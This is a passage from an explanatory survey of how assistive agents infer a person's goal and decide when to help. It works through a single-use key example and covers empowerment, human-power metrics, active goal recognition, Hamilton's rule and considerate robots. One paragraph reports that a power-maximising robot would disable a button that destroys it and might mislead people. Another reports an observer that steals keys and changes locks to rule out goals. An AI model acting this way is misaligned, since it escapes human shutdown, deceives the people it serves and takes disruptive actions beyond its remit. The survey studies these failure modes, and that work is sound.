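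Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Two agents are in separate locked rooms, and the one with a key has more control over its future, even if it decides to stay. Yang and colleagues add that this control can't be measured just by counting the places somebody can reach. If somebody else decides which room a person ends up in, that person has lost influence over the outcome, even though both rooms are still possible.

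### Giving the other agent more choices

An observer can try to widen the other agent's options directly. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to do this without estimating any goal. They reasoned that agents with very different goals usually benefit from being able to reach more states. Each helper maximised the other agent's choice, added up over time with a discount. Franzmeyer and colleagues proposed three measures of choice:

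- discrete choice, the number of different states the agent could be in after n steps
- entropic choice, the entropy of the agent's state after n steps, which also depends on how likely each state is
- immediate choice, the entropy of the agent's next action

An agent that is equally likely to reach any of four states has a discrete choice of 4 and an entropic choice of 2 bits. If it reaches one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its discrete choice is still 4 but its entropic choice falls to 0.24 bits. Entropic and immediate choice therefore depend on the agent's habits as well as its surroundings. By these measures, a person who walks straight towards one goal has little choice, even if they could reach others.

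In one test, the other agent needed the helper to hold a door open by standing on a switch so that it could reach its target. Only helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to do this. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, a helper that maximised the other agent's immediate choice did about as well as one trained on that agent's actual reward.

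In a game of tag, three helpers trained to increase how much choice a fleeing agent had protected it better than helpers trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because the choice measure gave the helpers feedback at every step, while the main penalty in the reward came only when a pursuer caught the agent. But in the foraging and tag games, they calculated how much choice the agent had directly from its decision rule, which an observer of a real person wouldn't have.

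### When more choice works against the goal

The same method failed when the other agent's target was at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper that looked only a short way ahead, but gave weight to later steps, blocked the entrance. A dead end offers few places to go next, so the helper could leave the agent more choices by keeping it out of the corridor. Helpers with a longer horizon stayed out of the way. Helpers using Assistance via Empowerment, an earlier method that Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested, blocked the corridor at horizons of 3 and 12 steps.

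A longer horizon doesn't remove the conflict, because achieving a goal often means giving up alternatives. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family who choose to have a child. They will have fewer options for holidays, but that would be a poor reason for an assistant to discourage them.

The paper's own method uses a version of empowerment, which measures how strongly an agent's actions affect what happens later. The assistant maximises

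E[Σ γᵗ × I(human's action at step t; later state)]

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that the person's action reveals about where they will end up. It is zero if every action leads to the same result.

To apply this to the key, suppose the person in the hall goes left towards A, goes right towards B, or stays, each with equal probability. If both doors are locked, all three moves leave them in the hall.

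| What the observer does | Where the person can end up | Mutual information | Average score at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the key | The hall | 0 bits | 0 |
| Opens one door | The hall or one room | 0.92 bits | −5 |
| Hands over the key | The hall or either room | 1.58 bits | 9 |

An observer that maximises the person's empowerment will hand over the key if it can, which is the best action. If it can't, it will open a door at once, because one open door gives the person more control than none, and it will have no reason to prefer door A to door B. An observer that avoids guessing the goal can therefore commit earlier, and on less evidence, than one that infers it. If the observer calculated empowerment using the person's actual habits instead of equal probabilities, it could take some account of their direction, but only indirectly.

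*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also proves a link between empowerment and reward. For a Boltzmann-rational human, and a horizon that is long enough,

√(empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (average reward)

where β measures the human's rationality and e is about 2.718. An assistant that raises empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the average reward. The proof assumes that the human can eventually reach every state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. But because the guarantee concerns an average over goals, an assistant could satisfy it and still block the goal of the person in front of it.

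The paper tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game in which a simulated human and a helper prepare dishes together. Its reward-inference baseline estimated what the human wanted and helped with that.

| Kitchen layout | Empowerment | Reward inference | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

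The empowerment method did best in all three kitchens. The reward-inference helper did about as well as a random helper in the first two and much worse in the third. The results show that helping without inferring the goal can work better than inferring it badly, but they don't show that it would work better than helping based on a good estimate of the goal.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

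Heitzig and Potham replaced mutual information with a measure based on goals. Let C(g) be the probability that a person would achieve goal g if they had it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

added up over all the goals they might have. A person who can achieve any one of k goals for certain has a power of log₂ k bits. ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. If ζ is 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes of probability ½ each, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

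The measure also accounts for people's mistakes. Somebody with too many options may pick the wrong one, so a robot that maximises this measure would offer about (exp(β) − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. When β and ζ are both 2, that is about six. A robot that maximises ordinary empowerment would offer as many as possible.

Such a robot would also check before obeying an irreversible order. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the robot starts again if the answers disagree. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the robot should ask for one confirmation and then obey. The order is then wrong only if the person made the mistake twice, so the chance of error falls from 10% to 0.01/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2%. A second confirmation would reduce the error further, but the delay would outweigh the benefit. This is close to the rule for the key, where the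 observer also acts once the evidence has a lead of two.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of the method in a grid world where a locked door stood between a simulated human and their target. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way without estimating where the human wanted to go. There was only one door, though, so the robot never had to choose between goals.

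In the single-use key example, opening either door would increase the person's power by the same amount. The robot would ignore the person's steps, even if they made one room nine times as likely as the other to be the goal. Heitzig and Potham ignore such evidence because people's goals change and their behaviour doesn't reveal them reliably. Their working hypothesis is that a robot can be both safe and useful without this information.

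They also describe less desirable results. A robot that expects to be very helpful would usually disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently take away the power that its help gives people. It would usually leave a pause button working, unless it expected people to pause it too often or to lose too much while it was paused. It might also mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs would help them achieve more of their goals. A rule designed to protect human power could therefore lead a robot to take some important decisions away from people.

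### Other people's options

Helping one person can reduce another's choices. An assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for everyone else to meet. Yang and colleagues studied this effect with an assistant that maximised one user's empowerment in a grid world where a bystander pursued a different goal. They measured how much less influence the bystander had over its own future than when the assistant acted at random.

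The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Designers can therefore reduce the problem by changing the objective, without making the assistant less capable.

Heitzig and Potham's objective includes everyone's power and gives extra weight to those who have least. If I_h is person h's power in bits, the total is

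−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I_h)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Take two people with one bit each, and set ξ to 1. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so the total is 0. If the robot takes away the first person's only choice, their term rises from ½ to 1, so the sum is greater than 1 and the total is negative, however much power the second person gains. A robot that follows this objective would not take away one person's last choice to give the other more.

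### How much is a wider choice worth?

If handing over the key takes only one step, it is clearly better than inferring the goal. The loss may be greater if the person is slow with the lock or needs instructions. Let c be the total loss, so that handing over the key is worth 10 − c. The largest c at which handing over the key is still the best choice depends on what the observer has already learned. The table gives these values, assuming that the observer could also hand over the key later on the same terms.

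| Current lead | Probability of the likelier room | Hand over the key if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.07 |

At even odds, the limit of 6.2 equals the observer's regret under its best policy without a handover. As evidence builds, the observer gains less from letting the person choose, so with a lead of two it should accept less than half the loss it would accept at the start. If it ignored the evidence, it would still hand over the key at a loss of 6 and score 4, whereas opening the likelier door would score 7.

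Widening the person's choices is worth more in a shared corridor, where the observer learns nothing about the goal by waiting. With three uninformative steps left, watching and then choosing a door is worth only 0.8, so the observer should hand over the key if the loss from doing so is below 9.2.

An observer can also combine the two approaches by using its posterior to weigh the options it preserves. In the delayed game, the average over goals can be an average over the posterior, b(g). The second part of the interim reward then becomes

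p × Σ b(g) × V*_g(s)

so the observer gives most weight to keeping the likelier goals within reach. It can do the same for the person's options, by multiplying the person's chance of achieving each goal by that goal's probability. In the key example, this would make opening door A better than opening door B after a step towards A, and handing over the key would still be better than either if the person could use it well.

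## What if helping costs the observer its own task?

Until now, the observer has lost nothing by using its key on the right door. Suppose it also needs that key for a task of its own, worth W points, which it can do at any time. If it opens a door for the person, even the right one, it can no longer do its own task.

### A key that the observer also needs

The best helping policy, watching and then helping, is worth 3.8, so it beats keeping the key only if W is below 3.8. At W = 3, the observer gains 0.8 by helping. At W = 5, it would lose 1.2, so it should do its own task.

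The comparison changes if the observer has already seen some evidence. Suppose W is 5 and the observer happened to notice the person's first step towards A. It should watch one more step. With probability 0.625 that step is also towards A, and opening door A is then worth 7. Otherwise the odds return to even and the observer keeps the key for its own task. This plan is worth 0.625 × 7 + 0.375 × 5 − 1 = 5.25, slightly more than the 5 from doing the task at once.

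The table gives the largest W at which the observer should still attend to the person. In the last column, the observer must do its own task immediately or lose it.

| Current lead | Own task can wait | Own task is now or never |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 8.93 | 8.93 |

At even odds the deadline makes no difference, because the observer starts a more valuable task immediately and never returns to a less valuable one. At a lead of one or two, the deadline matters because it prevents the observer from returning to its own task if the next step is disappointing.

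Deadlines matter more when the observer's own task requires its time rather than its key. Suppose the observer must leave for a valuable appointment after a fixed number of steps, and the person will be gone by the time it returns. The observer can open a door and still keep the appointment, but it has less time to learn which door to open.

| Steps before the observer must leave | Value of watching and helping |
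|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.375 |
| 3 | 2.94 |
| No deadline | 3.8 |

With three steps available, the observer should wait if the lead is one after the first step, but open a door at the same lead after the third, because the key would otherwise go unused. It therefore needs less evidence to act as the deadline approaches. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) lists decisions under a deadline among several settings in which falling thresholds are optimal.

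How long a task stays available can also be evidence of its value. In *Grab It Before It's Gone*, Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2025) analysed a reward that may be positive or negative and disappears at a random time that depends on which it is. One application is an employer interviewing a candidate who may accept another offer. Strong candidates tend to leave sooner, so a candidate's continued availability is evidence of weakness. Suppose strong candidates leave with probability 0.2 per day and weak ones with probability 0.1. If a candidate is initially as likely to be strong as weak, the probability of strength falls to 0.36 if they are still available after five days, before the employer counts anything learned in the interview. Campbell and colleagues proved that the employer should hire when its confidence that the candidate is strong first reaches a threshold, which may rise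 at some times and fall at others. An observer that postpones a task of uncertain value may face the same problem if other people would have taken a good task quickly.

### Working while the other agent reveals its goal

Most goal-recognition programs are designed for an observer that watches continuously and has nothing else to do. Amato and Baisero (2019) dropped both assumptions in *Active Goal Recognition*. In their example, a household robot has to clean a bathroom and fetch food while working out which door a person will want opened.

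They combine the two jobs into one planning problem. Each state records the observer's situation, the other agent's situation and the other agent's hidden goal. The observer chooses among three kinds of action, each with its own cost:

- task actions, which advance the observer's own job, with cost c_P
- observation actions, which show where the other agent is, with cost c_O
- decision actions, which act on a guess about the goal, with cost c_D

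The reward at each step is minus the cost of the chosen action, so a negative cost is a gain. The resulting problem is a POMDP, so its solution balances the observer's work against the value of information.

In one experiment, an agent walks along a corridor with 21 doors and waits at the one it wants. Only the observer can open the doors. The observer earns 10 points for a step of work and loses 2 for a look at the agent, so looking leaves it 12 points worse off than working. Opening the right door when the agent is there earns 100, and any other attempt loses 100. An attempt that succeeds with probability p earns 200p − 100 on average, which is more than the 10 points from a step of work only when p is above 0.55.

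The best policy was to work for the first few steps without looking, because many doors would still be possible and an early look would show little. The observer then checked on the agent, opened the door if the agent was waiting, and otherwise went back to work before checking again.

In the other experiment, the agent had to visit four stations in a room and needed help at the last one. The observer, which could not always see the agent, worked at its own workstation until the agent was likely to be near its final station, then went to find it. It helped at steps 13 to 16, compared with steps 12 to 14 for an observer that could always see the agent.

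Amato and Baisero ran each policy 1,000 times and compared the average scores.

| Observer | Corridor | Room with stations |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the agent at all times, free of charge | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Balances work and observation | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Only does its own work | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Only helps the agent | 68.1 | 53.3 |

In the corridor, the balanced observer lost only 8% of the score it could have achieved with free information, and in the room it lost 2%. It was less certain of the goal much of the time, but this had little effect because it caught up before it needed to act.

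Delaying works here because the agent keeps moving when nobody is watching. The observer with the key would also benefit if the person kept walking while the observer worked. Suppose a single look takes 1 point off the score and shows how many more steps the person has taken one way than the other. One look after five steps would identify the right door 89.6% of the time and score about 5.9, compared with 3.8 for watching every step. But the observer would have to be sure that the person would still be there.

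These experiments penalize mistakes but don't make them permanent. An observer that opens the wrong door in the corridor loses 100 points, equal to ten steps of work, and can still open the right one later. The results therefore support delaying observation but don't show how much certainty an irreversible action needs. The solver also had trouble with larger problems and reached its limit at about 6,000 states.

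### Looking for evidence without doing damage

Shvo and McIlraith (2020) studied observers that go and look for evidence, in a separate paper also titled *Active Goal Recognition*. Their program searches for landmarks, facts that must become true at some point on every route to a goal. If every route to the airport passes the library and no route to the station does, a drone sent to the library can help the observer tell which of the two someone is heading for.

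In all seven test domains, the active observer identified the goal earlier than the passive one. The largest improvement was in a dock-loading domain, where the active observer settled on the right goal with 65.9% of the observations still to come, compared with 44.1% for the passive observer. The comparison favours the active observer because it leaves out the time that observer needs to carry out its plans, which a robot with its own work would have to count.

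Gathering evidence can be irreversible. Shvo and McIlraith require the observer's plan to be "non-intervening", meaning it leaves every candidate goal achievable. When they removed this restriction and gave the observer disruptive actions, such as stealing keys and changing locks, the planner eliminated candidate goals by making them impossible. An observer could jam door B and become certain that the person would not enter it, without learning whether they had wanted to.

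Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, returned to a probabilistic model but left out the observer's own task. Their observer moves around a grid with a limited field of view and tries to identify one of three goals. Its reward at each step is

Σ b(g)²

where b(g) is its probability for goal g. For two goals, this is 0.5 at even odds and 0.82 when one goal has a probability of 0.9. The observer also learns from seeing nothing. If the agent would have passed a particular spot on its way to A, its absence makes B more likely.

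This extra inference improved results in every condition, but neither way of choosing movements was always better. On a large grid with the agent starting close by, a program that planned ahead found the right goal in 86% of trials, against 80% for one that simply moved towards the agent's most likely position. When the agent started far away, the planner's success rate fell to 30% and the simpler program's to 60%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the planner didn't look far enough ahead, since it searched only about four steps on large grids.

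This observer has no task of its own, so it has no reason to stop watching, because more certainty always earns more reward. The designer of a working robot would have to assign a value to its time, as Amato and Baisero did. Zhang and colleagues criticise that approach because the designer has to set the rewards by hand, but a reward for certainty alone doesn't determine how much of its own work the robot should give up.

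### When to stop watching and explore

Watching can also help the observer with its own task, since other agents may know something useful. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies when people stop watching others and find things out for themselves. In the game it uses, a player has to reach a treasure chest behind a coloured barrier. One of several wizards holds the amulet that opens the barrier, but the player doesn't know which wizard. Another character may know, but may be heading for a different chest.

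Moving takes 3 points per step, testing a wizard takes 5, and watching another character takes 1. The proposed rule compares the cost of exploring now with

expected cost of watching = Σ p_i × (c × T_i + C_i)

Each i is a hypothesis about what the other character wants and believes, and p_i is its probability. T_i is the number of steps the player would have to watch to identify the right wizard or reject the hypothesis. c is the cost per step, and C_i is the cost of the player's remaining plan. The player watches if this total is lower, and repeats the comparison after every step.

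For example, suppose the player would lose 30 points by exploring now. If it watches instead, it loses one point per step, and the other character is equally likely to reveal the wizard after 4 steps or after 10. The player would then lose another 15 points completing its plan. The expected loss from watching is 0.5 × (4 + 15) + 0.5 × (10 + 15) = 22 points, so the player should watch. If the player were already beside the wizards and would lose only 20 points by exploring, it should explore.

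Ying and colleagues recruited 321 people for four experiments and analysed the results of 298. The number of steps people watched closely matched the rule's predictions, with a concordance of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. None of three simpler models exceeded 0.21. One of them inferred the other character's goal but didn't compare costs, and it predicted too much watching. On three maps where the player started near the wizards, people hardly watched at all, as the full rule predicted.

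People also considered what each character could reveal. They watched an expert when there were many wizards, but when there were few, they watched a novice who was about to test one, because the result would narrow the search considerably.

Overall, people watched more than the rule recommended. Ying and colleagues suggest they may have been curious, unsure about the other characters, or generally inclined to gather more evidence. People lost little by watching longer, and no mistake in the game was permanent, so the study doesn't show whether they would watch longer still before an irreversible action.

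The game also differs from the corridor in that its other characters move only when the player watches them, so working first and looking later would reveal nothing extra. An observer deciding when to look needs to know whether evidence will accumulate while it isn't watching.

### How much should the other agent's goal count?

Comparing W with 3.8 assumes that a point for the person is worth as much as a point for the observer. Biologists have a well-known rule for cases where the two may count differently. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which a gene for helping relatives is likely to spread:

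r × B ≥ C

Hamilton's rule favors helping when rB > C, where B is the benefit to the recipient, C is the cost to the helper, and r is their genetic relatedness. Suppose a lioness can save her sister's cub at an expected cost to herself of 0.25 offspring. Her sister gains 1 offspring, and r between the sisters is 0.5, so the weighted benefit is 0.5. This exceeds the cost, so helping satisfies the rule.

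Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted this to robots by replacing relatedness with relative importance:

r = importance of the other robot's task / importance of the helper's task

Unlike genetic relatedness, this ratio can be greater than 1. In a simulation, eight robots moved towards separate targets and moved away from any robot that came too close. When one robot's task had an importance of 1,000,000, another's 1,000 and the rest 1, the other robots changed course to avoid hindering the robot with the most important task.

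The rule only makes sense if benefits and costs are in the same units. In Butler and Egerstedt's first attempt, a robot's own cost measured its speed away from its target, while the benefit to its neighbour measured a change in speed. They solved this by expressing both as changes in the rate of progress. They then proved that if all the robots follow the rule and any two that interact affect each other, one robot's setback is offset by another's gain, so the importance-weighted total of a measure of progress never has the wrong sign.

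That solution works for robots moving towards targets, but it doesn't provide a way to compare the value of delivering a parcel with that of opening a door, so the designer still has to specify how important each task is. The rule also accounts for only the immediate effect of an action, so a robot following it would not anticipate needing a key that it was about to break. Butler and Egerstedt leave planning ahead for future work.

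For the key, r can multiply the person's gain of 10 and loss of 20, while W and the time spent watching count in full. Waiting for a lead of two is then worth 7r − 3.2, and waiting for a lead of three about 8.93r − 5.57.

| Weight on the person's goal (r) | Best lead to wait for | Largest own task worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 12.3 |

An observer that gives the person's goal half weight should keep its key for almost any task. One that gives the goal double weight should give up a task worth more than the help, but it should also wait for more evidence, because opening the wrong door matters twice as much. No positive weight justifies opening a door at even odds, because doing so hurts the person on average.

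### Staying out of other agents' way

An observer may not intend to help at all, but its own task can still affect other people. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, added other agents' prospects to a robot's reward. Where the side-effect penalties discussed earlier measure the robot's own abilities, this method measures what others can expect to achieve after the robot has finished:

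α₁ × (robot's own reward) + α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state)

Each V is a possible account of how good the final state is for others, and P(V) is its probability. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₂ is 0, the robot ignores everyone else.

They tested a related version, in which the agents act at the same time, in a game with one reusable key. Two agents each needed the key to enter a factory and make a box. The table shows how the first agent behaved as its concern for the second increased, with α₁ fixed at 1.

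| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the first agent did | Its reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returned the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Let the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Both changes in behaviour follow Hamilton's rule. By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 point and saves the other 90, so returning it is worthwhile if the weight exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. By going second, it loses 8 points and saves the other agent 8, which requires a weight above 1. A very small amount of concern therefore produced most of the benefit. If the key could be used only once, the first agent couldn't return it, and being considerate would mean giving up its own box.

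Alamdari and colleagues also proposed a version that penalises making others worse off than they were at the start but gives no credit for making them better off. In the key example, it would subtract 20 for opening the wrong door and add nothing for opening the right one, so the observer would always keep the key for itself. This version is therefore unsuitable for a robot that should help, though it suits one that should stay out of the way.

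A later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), interprets α₂ as a budget for how much the robot will give up so that someone else can carry out a task. If the budget is 4 points and the other person will attempt the task with probability 0.75, the robot should give up at most 4 × 0.75 = 3 points to keep the task possible.

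The budget is meaningful only if the agents' rewards are measured in comparable units. If one agent's rewards are recorded on a scale ten times larger, the same coefficient gives it ten times the influence. The 2021 paper acknowledges this problem and says suitable coefficients may be hard to find. It also leaves open where a realistic set of probabilities about other people's interests would come from.

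A high coefficient can leave third parties worse off. In one example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to one of them. With a coefficient of 1 on the owner, the robot walks round the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too.

### Whose task is it?

The right weight depends partly on who gave the observer its task. Suppose the person walking towards the rooms also asked the observer to use the key on a cupboard. W and the value of an open door then both benefit the same person, so the observer doesn't have to weigh one person's interests against another's. It should choose whichever that person would value more, and if W is 3, it should watch and then help.

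The person's goal may also change what the assigned task is worth. Suppose the cupboard holds something worth 6 to a person going to A and nothing to a person going to B. The task is then worth 3 on average when A and B are equally likely, 5.4 when A is two steps ahead, and 0.6 when B is two steps ahead. Opening the likelier door is worth 7 whether A or B is two steps ahead, so the observer should still help, but it gains much less by helping when A is ahead. An observer that gave the task a fixed value would miss this difference.

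If somebody else assigned the task, the observer gives up that person's benefit to help a stranger. At W = 3, a delivery robot that breaks its key in a stranger's door raises the combined total by 0.8, but the customer loses 3 and gets nothing in return. The total is higher only if both people's points are comparable and count equally, and even then a higher total doesn't show that the robot is entitled to make the exchange.

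The person who assigned the task can settle part of this in advance by saying how much of it the robot may sacrifice for others. An allowance of 1 point would let the robot wait a step for someone or return a shared key, but not use up a key it needs for a task worth 3 points. This limits the harm to the customer even if the robot overestimates how much the stranger would benefit.

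## What if the observer's model of the other agent is wrong?

Waiting for a lead of two is the best policy for the single-use key if the person steps the right way 75% of the time. Suppose the observer assumes 75% but the true rate is 60%. Each step should then multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3. At a lead of two, the observer believes that the likelier door has a probability of 0.9, but the true probability is 2.25 / 3.25, or about 0.69. Opening that door is then worth 0.77 on average instead of 7, and the lead takes an average of 3.85 steps to appear instead of 3.2. As a result, the observer's average score is −3.1 instead of the expected 3.8.

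| Lead required | Believed probability | True probability | Believed value of the policy | True value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 3.8 | −3.1 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.77 | 3.36 | −5.0 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.84 | 1.83 | −8.4 |

An observer that knew the true figure would not use the key. Waiting for a larger lead makes opening the door safer, but the extra watching lowers the score by more than the added safety raises it. An observer that makes the opposite mistake, assuming 60% when the truth is 75%, never uses the key and misses the 3.8 points it could have earned.

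In one encounter, the observer has little chance to notice its error, because the lead arrives only about half a step later than expected. Over many encounters, it would find that it opened the wrong door 31% of the time instead of 10%, but an observer with one key never builds up that record. Watching for much longer would also correct the error, because most steps still favour the right door, and their share would settle near 60%. Watching longer makes some other errors worse.

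### When the true goal is not on the list

Suppose the person wants a third room, C, which lies beyond A and is missing from the observer's model. The person's steps favour A, so the observer reaches a lead of two after 3.2 steps on average and opens a door. Both doors are wrong, so it scores −23.2. If more than about 14% of people wanted C, the observer would score higher by never using its key.

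Watching for longer makes this error worse. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, so every step towards C raises the observer's confidence in A. The observer also becomes confident if C lies straight ahead and the person drifts left and right at random. Random drifting takes four steps on average to produce a lead of two, and the observer then gives one of the doors a probability of 0.9.

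Adding "neither room" to the list helps when the person is drifting. If a person who wants neither room is equally likely to step either way, each pair of opposite steps raises the odds of "neither" against A by a third. But it doesn't help when the person walks steadily past A to C, because steady steps towards A count against "neither". In that case, the observer needs to have included C in the list.

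Some recent systems use language models to generate possible goals during an interaction. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game to an open-ended, changing set of goals. Its program, GOOD, talks with the user, and a language model proposes sets of goals that fit the conversation. The model then compares the sets in pairs and judges which is more likely. An outright win adds 2 to a set's win count, and an outright loss adds 2 to its loss count. The program acts on a set once its estimated win rate is at least 85% with little variance, and drops a set once its loss count reaches 7.

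Human raters scored GOOD's actions in a simulated household at 63%, compared with 44% for a program that chose actions from the whole conversation without tracking goals. In grocery shopping, the scores were 75% and 65%. These results support tracking goals explicitly, but the users were simulated and mistakes were easy to undo. After a failed action, the household program could reset the house and replay the steps that had worked.

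The 85% is also a threshold on a set's estimated win rate, not the probability that the set is right. Three outright wins and no losses give an estimated win rate of 7/8, which is enough for the program to act. A wrong set can win those comparisons if the alternatives are worse. The language model can rate both sets unlikely, which counts as a loss for each, but this protects the user only if the model detects that something is missing.

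Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combined conversation with observed actions. Their cooking robot, BALI, can also ask questions. It asks when

entropy of its beliefs > cost of interrupting × log(number of plausible goals)

The penalty for asking a question is highest just after the robot has asked one, and then falls. At a penalty of 0.5, the robot would ask a question when four recipes were equally likely. It would not ask if one recipe had a probability of 0.9 and the other three split the rest equally, because the entropy would then be only 31% of its maximum.

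In 967 simulated cooking tasks, BALI added 4.9 unnecessary steps per meal when it had no list of recipes and couldn't ask questions. When it could ask about two questions per meal, still without the list, it added 4.1 with a small language model and 3.1 with a larger one. GOOD, which learns only from dialogue, added 13.4. When Ghose and colleagues gave BALI the full list of 30 recipes, it added only 1.9 even without questions, so not knowing the possible goals accounted for much of the difficulty.

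BALI's rule for asking has two weaknesses when actions are irreversible. A robot that is confident in the wrong recipe doesn't ask, because its beliefs have low entropy. The rule also doesn't account for the robot's next action, so the robot needs no more certainty to pour the sauce than to fetch a bowl.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The odds in the key example triple with each step because each step is an independent choice. A person might instead choose a direction once, correctly with probability 0.75, and keep to it for several steps. The first step would then provide three-to-one evidence, and the rest would add none.

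An observer that treats the steps as independent evidence estimates a probability of 0.9 after two steps, when the true probability is still 0.75. It opens the door and scores 0.5 on average, whereas acting after the first step would have scored 1.5. After five steps, its estimate is 0.996, the true probability is still 0.75, and its average score has fallen to −2.5. Further watching makes the observer more overconfident until the person makes a new decision, such as which way to turn at a junction. The observer can avoid this error by treating each decision, rather than each step, as a new piece of evidence.

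Independence also matters for guarantees about helping. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a person who repeatedly chooses among several options and a robot that can override each choice. Suppose the person's choices are independent and the best option is the one they choose most often. A robot that always picks the person's most frequent choice so far then has limited regret, however long the task lasts:

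expected regret ≤ Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

μ* is the average reward of the best option and f* is how often the person chooses it, while μᵢ and fᵢ are the same quantities for each other option. With two options whose rewards differ by 1 point, the limit is 7.5 if the person chooses the better one 75% of the time, and about 49 if they choose it 60% of the time.

### A person who is still learning what they want

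The guarantee fails if the person doesn't yet know which option is best. In Chan and colleagues' model, the assistive bandit, the person learns this from the rewards. In each round the person suggests an option, the robot decides which option to take, and only the person sees the reward. The person's choices are no longer independent, because each one depends on what happened in earlier rounds.

Suppose a person can visit A or B repeatedly. They know that A is always worth 5 points. B is worth 10 points on 70% of visits and nothing on the rest, an average of 7, but they don't know this. If their first visit to B is worth nothing, they go back to A. A robot that copies their most frequent choice may soon take them to A as well, and from then on neither of them tries B again. Further visits to A teach the person nothing, because they already know what it is worth. The robot sees the person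 keep choosing A and grows more certain that they prefer A, while the person loses an average of 2 points per visit.

Chan and colleagues proved that a robot and a learner can lock each other in like this with a probability above zero. They also measured how badly an observer can misread a learner. The observer watched five choices by simulated people using one of five learning strategies. It assumed that these people already knew the best option and only occasionally chose another by mistake. For three of the strategies, the observer then gave the true rewards a lower probability density than it had before watching.

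Help from a robot that mistakes a learner for an expert can be worse than no help. In one simulation, a person usually chose the best option so far and sometimes experimented. Compared with no help, a robot with the right model of how the person learned raised the total reward over 50 rounds by 2.13, while a robot that assumed the person was an expert lowered it by 3.95.

Watching longer corrects the error only if the person keeps gaining experience. Chan and colleagues showed that the robot can ensure this by trying every option now and then, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise following the person's most frequent choice. The pair then settles on the best option, provided that the person most often suggests whichever has the best average so far. But this method relies on trying options that may turn out to be bad, and an observer with one key can't arrange trial visits. It would have to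 let the person learn about both rooms in some other way before opening either.

### A goal that changes

People also change their minds, and Baker and colleagues' best model of how observers infer a moving agent's goal allowed for this. Suppose the observer gets its key late, when the person has already taken ten more steps towards A than towards B, and the person then decides on B. An observer that assumes a fixed goal needs to see eleven steps in a row towards B before it considers B more likely, and this delay grows the longer it has watched the person head for A.

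An observer that allows a 5% chance at each step that the person changes goal recovers faster. The probability it gives A never exceeds about 0.97, however long the person has walked towards A, and B becomes the more likely room after three steps in a row towards it. Watching therefore corrects this error if the observer's model includes changes of goal.

But watching can't reveal a change that hasn't happened yet. If the person has a one-in-five chance of switching rooms after the observer acts, a probability of 0.9 for A becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 by the time they arrive. Opening door A is then worth 2.2 instead of 7. The observer gains by acting later, even if it learns nothing in the meantime, because the person has less time left to switch.

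Open-ended systems handle some changes in an agent's goal. In Ma and colleagues' example, a shopper who first asks for cake ingredients later specifies a vanilla cake for 12 people and rules out dairy. Ghose and colleagues tested BALI only with fixed final goals and left changing goals for future work.

### An agent that misleads on purpose

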